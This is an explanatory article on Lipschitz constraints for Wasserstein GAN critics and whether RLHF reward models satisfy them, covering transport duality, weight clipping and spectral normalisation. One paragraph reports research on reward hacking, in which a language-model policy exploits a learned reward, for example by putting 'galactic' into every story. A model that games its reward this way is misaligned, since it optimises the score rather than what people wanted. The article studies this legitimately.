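# Lipschitz constraints on Wasserstein GAN critics, and whether reward models can satisfy them

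## Critics, reward models and the Lipschitz condition

A Wasserstein GAN is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce artificial data, usually images. The generator produces samples, the critic scores them, and training adjusts the generator so that its samples score higher. The mathematics behind the method holds only if the critic's score changes no faster than its input, which is called the Lipschitz condition. A reward model does a similar job in the training of language models. It scores responses for quality, and training pushes the language model towards responses with higher scores. Ordinary reward-model training does not limit how fast the score can change.

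### Functions with a limited slope

A function f is Lipschitz if there is some number K such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K \cdot d(x, y),$$

where d is the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant, and a function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1. On a graph, this means that no straight line through two points of the curve is steeper than K. For f(x) = 3x every such line has slope 3, so the constant is 3. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no constant at all. Between 0 and 0.01 it rises by 0.1, which is ten times the distance; between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the distance; and the ratio keeps growing as the interval shrinks. Yet the square root has no jumps and never leaves the range from 0 to 1 on that interval, so neither continuity nor a bounded output is enough. The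 domain matters too: x² has constant 2 between 0 and 1 and no constant on the whole line.

It is impossible to check every pair of inputs to a network, so in practice people look at the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the score with respect to the input. A differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points) is 1-Lipschitz exactly when the norm of its gradient never exceeds 1. If the norm were above 1 somewhere, a short enough step in the steepest direction would change the score by more than the length of the step. Conversely, if the norm never exceeds 1, the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance along the straight segment from x to y, so the total change cannot exceed the distance between them.

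The domain has to be convex so that the walk stays inside it. For example, a function could equal 0 between 0 and 1, equal 10 between 2 and 3, and be undefined in the gap. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, but its values at 1 and 2 differ by 10 even though those points are only one unit apart. Similarly, someone who measures a network's gradient only on separate clusters of data can miss a steep change between them.

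Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which puts kinks in the function where no gradient exists. A Lipschitz function still has a gradient almost everywhere, and if it has a single output, its Lipschitz constant is still the largest gradient norm, according to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) notes that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its constant is the largest gradient norm on any piece.

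Whether a network is 1-Lipschitz depends on how the distance between inputs is measured, so the claim is incomplete unless it names the distance. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) gives the gradient criterion for any norm on the inputs. The constant is the supremum of the gradient's dual norm, which is the largest rate of change along a step of length 1, measured in the chosen norm. For example, a function that adds up all 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has a constant of about 111, the square root of 12,288, under Euclidean distance. Its constant is 12,288 if the distance is the largest change in any single value, and 1 if the distance is the sum of all the absolute changes.

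### From discriminator to critic

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator receives either a real training example or a generated sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between k updates that make the discriminator better at telling real from generated and one update that makes the generator's samples more likely to pass as real. The 2014 experiments used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Ideally, training ends with a generator that reproduces the data distribution and a discriminator that outputs ½ for every input.

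The discriminator outputs a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound causes a problem early in training, when the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator gives them a probability of being real close to 0. The output is nearly flat there, so a slightly better sample gets almost the same probability and the generator has little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues eased this problem by having the generator maximise the logarithm of the probability of "real" instead of minimising the logarithm of the probability of "generated".

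Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, made a deeper change. They replaced the probability with a score that can be any real number, and called the scoring network a critic. The critic's training looks for the function f that achieves

$$\max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)],$$

the largest possible gap between the average score of real data and the average score of generated data. Take the restriction on f away and, as long as the two distributions differ, the problem has no solution, because multiplying every score by ten turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 20. With the restriction in place the best gap is finite, and a duality theorem equates it with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The value 1 is only a convention: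 a limit of K gives K times the same distance. Some limit there must be.

In a toy example, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a discriminator and a critic to optimality to separate two Gaussian distributions. The discriminator quickly learned to distinguish them and then gave no reliable gradient, while the critic converged to a nearly linear function with a usable slope everywhere. The critic's slope with respect to its input is the generator's training signal, because backpropagation carries the derivative of the score through the sample and into the generator's weights.

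### Reward models

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or funny. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model began as a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers removed its last layer, which normally produces scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and trained the model to output a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a new linear layer produces that number at the last token of the text. The design has changed little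 since, though the networks have grown. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, puts a linear layer on top of a 72-billion-parameter language model.

The loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ to be σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function. Training maximises the probability of the choices that people in fact made, or equivalently minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

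$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\right].$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 5 points higher, the probability is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. For a similar reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

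The loss only weakly constrains the scale of the scores. If labelers split 73 to 27 over a pair, the best gap between the two scores is about 1. But if all the labels agree, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, in which predicted probabilities converge to 1 and the score margin can grow excessively. Short training probably limits the growth (*Nemotron-Cascade* got its best results from a single pass over the data), but developers choose it for other reasons. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that reward models trained in different settings can have very different output ranges, although in its experiments the later training of the language model still worked well.

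For the Lipschitz condition, the most important feature of the formula is that it omits the distance between y⁺ and y⁻. A reward gap of 5 lowers the loss by the same amount whether the two responses differ by one word or have no words in common.

### Training a policy on the reward

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy and writes as π. The usual objective is

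$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which this stage of training started, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a β of 0.05, and 0.0325 with its larger reward models.

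*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* justifies the penalty as a way to limit over-optimisation, where training past some point raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. The penalty also keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This matters because a reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons can give badly wrong values to unfamiliar inputs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this weakness at length in *RLHF Deciphered*.

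Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, as the current standard for rewards, but argue that preference models remain valuable for open-ended work where no program can verify the answer. Their experiments show over-optimisation in a recent language model, which they trained for 200 steps against a reward model of clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. The reward kept climbing, while the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues did not measure the slope of either reward model, so their result is evidence that a policy can exploit a learned score, but does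 not show whether steepness contributed.

### The same job without the limit

Critics and reward models both produce scores that another model is trained to increase. The Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the critic's score can change, while the KL penalty used with a reward model discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. The penalty does not make the reward function any less steep. It also depends only on the probabilities of texts, not on how similar they are. Shifting probability from one response to a near-copy with a much higher reward incurs the same penalty as shifting it to an entirely different response that is equally likely under the reference model.

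Other differences also make the comparison less direct. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the derivative of the reward cannot easily pass back through a response into the policy, the way it passes through an image into a generator. In standard training the policy receives only the scores, and a steep reward affects it through the differences between the scores of sampled responses. The critic also keeps changing during training. Arjovsky and colleagues updated theirs five times for every update of the generator, whereas a reward model often stays frozen throughout policy training. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), which does keep retraining the reward model, writes its objective in the critic's form but acknowledges that the reward model "does not satisfy the Lipschitz continuity" that the form requires.

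Whether a reward model is Lipschitz is really three questions, each needing different evidence. The first is whether the model has a finite Lipschitz constant at all. That depends on its architecture, the set of possible inputs and how the distance between inputs is measured. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee a finite constant, since the square root function is continuous on [0, 1] but doesn't have one.

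A reward model's Lipschitz constant can be finite but as large as a million. Dividing every reward by a million would make such a model 1-Lipschitz and keep its ranking of responses intact. But the predicted preference probabilities would move towards one half, and in the policy's objective, dividing the reward by K has the same effect as multiplying β by K. Whether a constant is small therefore depends on how strong the preferences are that the reward must express. If two responses are 0.1 apart, their rewards under a 1-Lipschitz model can differ by at most 0.1, so the Bradley-Terry formula cannot predict a preference stronger than 52.5%, even if every labeler chose the same response.

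Training with the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee that a reward model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A particular model might have a small slope because of its initialization or because it trained only briefly, but nothing in the loss keeps the slope small. Wasserstein GAN training adds an explicit mechanism to limit the critic's slope. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such mechanism, and on pairs where the labels agree, it keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, however close together the responses are.

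## Why the Wasserstein distance needs a 1-Lipschitz critic

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to move the probability mass of one distribution so that it matches another, where work is mass times the distance it moves. A theorem expresses this distance in terms of critics instead, but it holds only for critics that obey a common limit on their slope.

### Transport plans

Think of each distribution as a set of piles with a total mass of 1. A transport plan lists how much mass goes from each pile of generated samples to each pile of real data. All the generated mass has to leave, and every real pile has to receive exactly its own amount. In mathematical terms, a plan is a joint distribution γ over pairs (x, y), where x alone follows the real distribution P and y alone follows the generated distribution Q. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest average distance that any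 plan achieves:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma \in \Pi(P,Q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\left[d(x, y)\right],$$

where Π(P, Q) is the set of all plans.

Suppose 60% of the real data sits at position 3 on a line and 40% at position 8, while half of the generated samples sit at 1 and half at 9. Here are two of the possible plans.

| Shipment | Distance | Mass in plan A | Mass in plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
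| 1 to 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9 to 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 9 to 8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Average distance** | | **2.0** | **6.0** |

Plan A may have the lowest cost, but the table does not prove that no plan costs less than 2. For images, there are far too many possible piles to search through the plans, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the minimum "highly intractable". They instead compute the distance as a maximum, using the dual form of the problem.

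### Duality

Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality equates this minimum with the critic's objective:

$$W(P, Q) = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)].$$

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality holds whenever the average distance from some fixed point is finite under both distributions. We can estimate its right-hand side by averaging the critic's scores over samples from each distribution.

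Half of the theorem takes one line to prove. Choose any plan γ and any 1-Lipschitz f. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\left[f(x) - f(y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\left[d(x, y)\right].$$

The equality holds because x follows P and y follows Q under every plan, so pairing them does not change either average. The inequality comes from applying the Lipschitz condition to each pair. So no critic's gap can exceed the cost of any plan. The harder half of the theorem is that the best critic's gap equals the cost of the best plan. When there are finitely many piles, this is a case of linear programming duality.

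The easy half is enough to solve the example. Take the critic f(x) = −|x − 3|, which peaks at 3 and falls by 1 per unit of distance on both sides. It scores the real piles at 0 and −5, for an average of −2, and the generated piles at −2 and −6, for an average of −4. The gap is 2 and plan A's transport cost is also 2, so no plan has a lower cost and no 1-Lipschitz critic has a larger gap.

The generated samples at 1 score −2, while the real data at 8 scores −5. So even a perfect critic does not rank every real point above every generated one, and its score does not measure how realistic a single sample is. The generator uses the slope of the score, which rises to the right at 1 and to the left at 9. In both places, that is the direction the mass has to move.

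If the critic stayed fixed, though, the generator would push all its samples to the peak at 3 and leave the real pile at 8 empty, a failure called mode collapse. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this becomes impossible if the critic reaches its optimum before each generator update, because the peak moves as the samples move. The conference version of their paper, *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), supports the argument with a run on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The generator found the circle first and then all eight clusters. *From Approximation to Emergence* more cautiously says that switching to the Wasserstein distance does not remove mode collapse or guarantee that the network has found the best critic. This caution seems right, since five critic updates per generator update may not bring the critic near its optimum.

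### Two point masses

The Wasserstein distance is useful because it shrinks as the generated samples move toward the real data. If all the data are at 0 and all the samples are at t > 0, the only transport plan moves everything from t to 0, so the distance is t. The critic f(x) = −x scores the data at 0 and the samples at −t, so the gap between its scores is also t.

The original GAN leads to a different measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* works out that if the discriminator is ideal, the value of the GAN objective is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

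$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

In the point-mass case, M puts half its mass at 0 and half at t. Each KL term compares a probability of 1 with a probability of ½, which gives log 2, so their average, the divergence, is also log 2. This value is the same at t = 100 and t = 0.001, and drops to 0 only at t = 0. If a generator moves its samples from 100 to 99, the divergence doesn't change, but the Wasserstein distance falls by 1.

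The critic passes this information to the generator. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if f is an optimal critic and the generator g with weights θ turns noise z into samples, then

$$\nabla_\theta W = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla_\theta f(g_\theta(z))\right]$$

wherever both sides exist. Here θ is just the position t, so f(g) = −t and the formula gives a gradient of 1. Gradient descent lowers t and brings the samples closer to the data.

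Two point masses are an extreme case. If P and Q are two broad bell curves, the Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks smoothly as they approach each other and provides a slope. Arjovsky and colleagues' case against the divergence depends on the assumption that real images and a generator's outputs each fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values. Two such sets can lie close together and still share almost no points. Their example is two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, for which the Wasserstein distance is |θ| and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is again log 2 for every nonzero θ.

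The Wasserstein distance avoids the jump in general, not only in examples. When a generator's weights change slightly, one valid transport plan moves each old sample to wherever the new generator sends the same noise. The distance between the old and new generated distributions is therefore at most the average distance the samples move, which is also small. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the real data changes by no more than that.

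### Taking the limit away

Without the Lipschitz condition, the critic f(x) = −kx has a gap of kt in the point-mass case, and this gap has no upper bound because k can be arbitrarily large.

Without the Lipschitz condition, the critic can also leave the generator with no direction for improvement. It could score the data at 1,000 and everything beyond t/2 at 0. This would separate real from generated samples perfectly, but the score would be flat at t, where the generator's samples are. The Lipschitz condition prevents this. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit, so to fall as far as possible between 0 and t, it must fall at that rate the whole way.

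Limiting the height of the scores would also keep the maximum finite, but the gap would not shrink as the samples approached the data. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, the best critic gives 1 to the data and −1 to the samples, so the gap is 2 for every nonzero t. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem. In general, the maximum under a height limit is a multiple of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Arjovsky and colleagues show that energy-based GANs, whose discriminator has an output between 0 and a fixed maximum, in effect minimise the same distance.

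Both limits belong to a family called integral probability metrics. Each member of the family is the largest gap in average score over some set of functions F:

$$d_F(P, Q) = \max_{f \in F} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(y)].$$

If F consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions, the result is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Maximum mean discrepancy, another member of the family, restricts f with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The best f then has a formula, so there is no critic to train, but the usual calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that with a narrow kernel, maximum mean discrepancy may saturate much as total variation does. Every member of the family can be written as a difference of average scores, so whether such an objective is a Wasserstein distance depends entirely on which functions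 F contains.

### One constant for every possible critic

Changing the limit from 1 to K multiplies the best gap by K, because dividing any K-Lipschitz critic by K makes it 1-Lipschitz. In the example with piles at 3 and 8, a limit of 5 would give a best gap of 10 instead of 2. The generator's gradient would point the same way but be five times as long, which a smaller learning rate can offset. K can be unknown as long as it stays constant.

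But K does have to be the same for every function that the critic could become in training. It isn't enough for each function to have its own finite constant. For example, the critics −x, −2x, −3x and so on all have finite constants, but those constants have no upper bound. Similarly, an ordinary ReLU network with fixed weights has a finite constant under Euclidean distance, but training updates can raise it without limit.

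If the critic's Lipschitz constant changes during training, the gaps in its scores also can't be compared between training steps. Suppose the generator moves its samples from t = 2 to t = 1 while the critic's slope grows from 1 to 3. The gap in scores rises from 2 to 3, even though the distance between the distributions has halved.

Arjovsky and colleagues obtain a common Lipschitz constant K by confining the critic's weights to a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. For example, the slope of the small network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) is never more than |w₁w₂|, which is finite for any particular pair of weights but has no upper limit over all pairs. If both weights must stay between −0.01 and 0.01, the slope can never exceed 0.0001. In a larger network, the product of the layers' largest stretch factors bounds the slope in the same way. That product varies continuously with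 the weights, and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. This maximum can serve as K for all weights in the set. Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping to keep the weights in the set.

This argument only bounds the critic's slope from above, and duality requires more. A network with confined weights can represent only some of the K-Lipschitz functions, so its best gap may be well below K·W. The gap is a fixed multiple of the true distance only if the network can represent a scaled copy of the optimal critic, with the same scale throughout training. Arjovsky and colleagues call the assumption that the network can represent an optimal critic "pretty strong".

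Measuring the Lipschitz constant of one trained reward model doesn't bound the constant for the whole set of functions the model could learn. If one set of weights had a constant of 20, a second training run, or further updates to the same model, could still produce a constant of 2,000.

### The slope of the best critic

Duality also determines how steep the best critic is along the lines on which the optimal plan moves mass. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) prove in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that, under some assumptions, its gradient there has norm exactly 1 and points towards the real data.

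The proof uses the inequality above. For the best critic and the best plan, the average of f(x) − f(y) equals the average of d(x, y). The score difference cannot exceed the distance on any pair, so the two must be equal on almost every pair that the plan joins. The critic therefore rises by exactly the length of the line from the generated point y to the real point x. Its slope along the line cannot exceed 1, so it must be 1 throughout, because the critic could not make up for a slower stretch elsewhere. The gradient has norm at most 1 and its component along the line is already 1, so it has no component perpendicular to the line.

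Gulrajani and colleagues assume that the space is compact, that the critic is differentiable on these lines, and that the plan moves all the mass. The critic −|x − 3| has a kink at its peak, so the statement does not apply there. If a real point is matched with an identical generated point, f(x) − f(y) = d(x, y) = 0 whatever the critic's slope, so the argument does not determine the slope there. The assumption that all the mass moves is plausible early in training, when real and generated images hardly overlap, but becomes less plausible as the generator improves. If the generator became perfect, no mass would move and a constant critic would be optimal.

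The theorem also covers only the pairs of points that the optimal transport plan matches. On a line between a real point and a generated point that the plan does not match, the optimal critic's gradient norm can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Whether the critic's loss tracks quality

If a critic's gap approximates a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, it should shrink as the generator's samples improve. Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of bedrooms, using three combinations of networks. Two used a convolutional critic, one with a convolutional generator and the other with a fully connected generator. In both runs, the gap fell during training and the pictures got visibly better. The third combination used a fully connected critic and generator, with learning rates so high that training failed. In that run, the gap stayed constant and the pictures remained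 bad.

*Wasserstein GAN* also plots the corresponding quantity for ordinary GANs, an estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This estimate often stayed close to log 2, its maximum, and with a convolutional generator it rose or stayed level while the images improved. The point-mass example predicts this contrast with the Wasserstein estimate.

The evidence is still fairly thin. Arjovsky and colleagues judged quality by eye, smoothed the curves and reported no correlation coefficient. They do not propose ranking models by the loss, because the scale factor depends on the critic's architecture and a finite network's estimate may differ from the true distance by an unknown amount. Training also sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or when the critic's optimiser used momentum. When it did, the loss rose sharply as the samples got worse.

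Gulrajani and colleagues trained large critics on only 1,000 handwritten digits and compared the estimated distance on those digits with the estimate on held-out digits. The two estimates diverged, both with weight clipping and with their own gradient penalty. With the penalty, the estimate on the training digits slowly rose even while the estimate on the held-out digits fell. The critic had overfitted, so its estimate no longer measured the distance between the generator's output and digits in general. Limiting the critic's slope does not prevent overfitting, because a critic can satisfy the limit and still fit the peculiarities of a small sample.

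A perfect critic would have trouble even with much larger samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a sample drawn from a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. Even if the sample size grows as a polynomial in the number of dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the Gaussian stays well above zero. Restricting the critic to a modest network can help. For discriminators with bounded payoffs, the monograph describes a result by Arora, Ge and colleagues in which the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of network parameters. With such a restricted critic, however, a small gap may mean either that the generated distribution is close to the real one or that the network is too weak to detect the difference.

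### Does the whole constraint matter?

Xu (2021), in *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs*, argues that the full Lipschitz condition may be stricter than necessary. No practical method satisfies it perfectly, Xu points out, and Wasserstein GANs do not always outperform other kinds. Xu therefore keeps the critic's objective and loosens the constraint. For every real point x and every generated point y, the average squared gradient norm along the line between them must be at most 1:

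$$\mathbb{E}_{z \text{ uniform on } [x,y]}\left[\|\nabla f(z)\|^2\right] \le 1.$$

Every 1-Lipschitz function satisfies this condition, but so do some steeper ones. For example, a critic can have a slope of 2 on a quarter of the line if it is flat on the rest.

The maximum is still the Wasserstein-1 distance, W. The difference between f(x) and f(y) is at most the length of the line between x and y times the average gradient norm on it. That average is at most the root mean square of the gradient norm, which is at most 1 here. So f(x) − f(y) is at most d(x, y) whenever x is real and y is generated. The proof of the upper bound uses only those pairs, so the maximum is at most W. It is also at least W, because every 1-Lipschitz function satisfies the looser condition.

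So the critic doesn't have to be 1-Lipschitz everywhere to give the right distance. The maximum would still be W if we required only that f(x) − f(y) ≤ d(x, y) for real x and generated y, with no limit on the gradient, but that condition is too loose to train a generator. If the data is at 0 and the samples are at 2, the critic could fall from 0 to −2 over the first unit and stay flat after that. The gap would be 2, which is correct, but the slope at the samples would be zero, so the generator would get no gradient. Xu's condition rules this critic out because its squared slope averages 2 over the line, above the limit of 1. To fall by 2 over a length of 2 within that limit, a critic must have a slope of 1 all the way. Xu shows that, in general, the best critic under this condition has the same unit gradient along transport lines as before, under the same assumptions about differentiability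 and mass that stays put.

An earlier method, Sobolev GAN, can limit the average squared gradient over all the lines instead of limiting it on each one. The critic can then be steep along parts of some lines if it is flat along parts of others. Xu argues that this constraint is sometimes too weak, and reports a toy example in which it does not ensure convergence.

A common limit is still necessary. Xu's condition applies the same bound of 1 to every function the critic may become, so it excludes the critic −kx, whose average squared gradient is k², for every k above 1. But it limits the slope only on lines between real and generated points, and only on average along each line.

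The relaxed version scored slightly better in the experiments. Xu compared it with a standard Wasserstein GAN that used the same optimisation method and the same number of sampled points per line. Xu scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features of real and generated images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the relaxed version reached 16.75 and the standard one 17.52. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 18.32 and 18.61. Xu reports the best score each model reached during training, so the comparison gives little evidence of how reliably either one gets there. Inception scores, a second metric, were nearly the same on CIFAR-10, at 7.93 against 7.89, each with a margin of 0.09.

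## Enforcing the constraint through the weights

One way to limit a critic's slope is to limit its weights. This works because a chain of functions can stretch a distance by at most the product of each function's maximum stretch. If one layer at most triples the distance between two inputs and the next at most doubles it, together they multiply it by at most six.

### The product bound

A linear layer computes Wx + b. The bias b shifts both outputs equally, so only the matrix W affects the distance between them, and it can stretch a Euclidean distance by at most its largest singular value, also known as its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. ReLU never increases a distance. A ReLU network with L layers therefore satisfies

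$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_L\| \cdot \|W_{L-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|.$$

If every factor is at most 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz on all inputs, not only those seen in training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant, describes this as by far the most common design.

In a network not designed this way, the product of the layers' spectral norms can be much higher than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But the scalings cancel, even with a ReLU between the layers, so the true constant is 1.

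The bound is exact only if each layer and its activation map the direction that the layer stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions usually don't line up. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* analyses an idealised case in which the directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value. Each activation between two layers then loosens the bound by a factor of about π, so for five layers the bound is about 100 times too high. The paper also reports results for small trained networks with two inputs, few enough to find the steepest slope by searching a grid. With four layers the bound was 33 and the true constant about 6.6. With ten layers the bound was 19,248 and the true constant about 17. A more careful method, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs, lowered the ten-layer bound only to 2,463.

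Dividing a finished network's output by the bound would make the network 1-Lipschitz, but it would leave the ten-layer network with a true constant of about 0.0009. If that network were a reward model, the rewards for two responses one unit apart could then differ by at most about 0.0009.

Computing the true constant instead is NP-hard even with two layers, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and each combination can give the network a different slope. Twenty hidden units allow about a million combinations. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves NP-hardness by constructing two-layer networks for which finding the steepest combination would also solve an optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

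### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues did not compute any of these norms. Their algorithm limits each weight separately:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 vectors of random noise, and turn the noise into images with the generator.
2. Compute how the gap between the average real score and the average generated score changes with each critic weight.
3. Change the weights to widen the gap, with a learning rate of 0.00005. The optimiser is RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.
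4. Set every critic weight above 0.01 to 0.01, and every one below −0.01 to −0.01.
5. After five rounds of steps 1 to 4, draw 64 new noise vectors and update the generator once to raise the critic's average score of its images. Then return to step 1.

Step 4 guarantees some Lipschitz constant, but its size depends heavily on the shape of the network. In an n by n matrix whose entries are at most c in absolute value, the squares of the entries add up to at most n²c². The spectral norm is at most the square root of that sum, so it cannot exceed cn. With c = 0.01 and a width of 64, each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 0.64, and the bound for ten such layers is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.01. The bound is 1 only at a width of 100. At a width of 512, the limit per layer is 5.12 and the bound for ten layers is about 12 million.

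Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. If the limit is large, the weights can take a long time to reach it, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. If the limit is small, gradients can vanish in a network with many layers. They also tried projecting the weights onto a sphere, found little difference, and kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well.

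A constant far from 1 does little harm if it stays the same, because RMSProp largely cancels the rescaling of the generator's gradient. The more serious problem is that clipping pushes the critic towards using few features. The critic's loss rewards steepness, and a clipped matrix reaches its largest possible norm, cn, only if every entry is at the limit and every row is a copy of the first row or its negative. Such a matrix has rank one, so its output depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs. If the entries are all at the limit but have random signs, the norm is only about 2c√n. At a width of 512, that is 0.45, compared with 5.12 for the rank-one matrix.

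Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues make this argument and support it with measurements in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In the first five layers of their clipped discriminator, a few singular values were much larger than the rest.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained critics to optimality on several toy datasets, holding the generated distribution fixed at the real data plus Gaussian noise. The clipped critics learned very simple approximations of the optimal critic and missed the finer structure of the data. Clipping also pushed the weights towards the two ends of the allowed range, as one would expect if training favours a steeper critic.

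Their other experiment used the Swiss Roll, a toy dataset in the shape of a spiral. The generator and the critic each had 12 layers with ReLU activations, and Gulrajani and colleagues tried clipping values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With each value, the gradient of the critic's loss grew or shrank exponentially from the last layer back to the first. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's matrix in turn, so even small changes in its size at each layer compound. If each of 12 layers halves or doubles the gradient, it shrinks or grows by a factor of 4,096. A usable clipping value has to keep the typical factor per layer near 1, and which value does so depends on the network's width and depth.

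Gulrajani and colleagues found similar problems with other limits on the size of the weights, including weight decay. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, helped somewhat, but very deep critics still often failed to converge. They do not claim that these failures always occur, and the bedroom pictures that Arjovsky and colleagues generated show that clipping can work.

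### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues limit the spectral norm directly. Before each use of a weight matrix W, they divide it by its spectral norm ‖W‖, which makes its largest singular value 1. This scales all the singular values equally, so a layer can pass on many features at once without exceeding the limit.

Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest one by power iteration:

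1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
3. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate of ‖W‖, and the result rescaled to length 1 is the new u.

Each round turns the vectors further towards the direction that W stretches most. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, for example, a round cuts the unwanted component to a quarter of its relative size. Each update changes the weights only a little, so Miyato and colleagues kept u from one update to the next, and a single round per update was enough. The estimate cannot exceed the true norm, so the normalised matrices tend to have norms slightly above 1. In training, the measured norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05.

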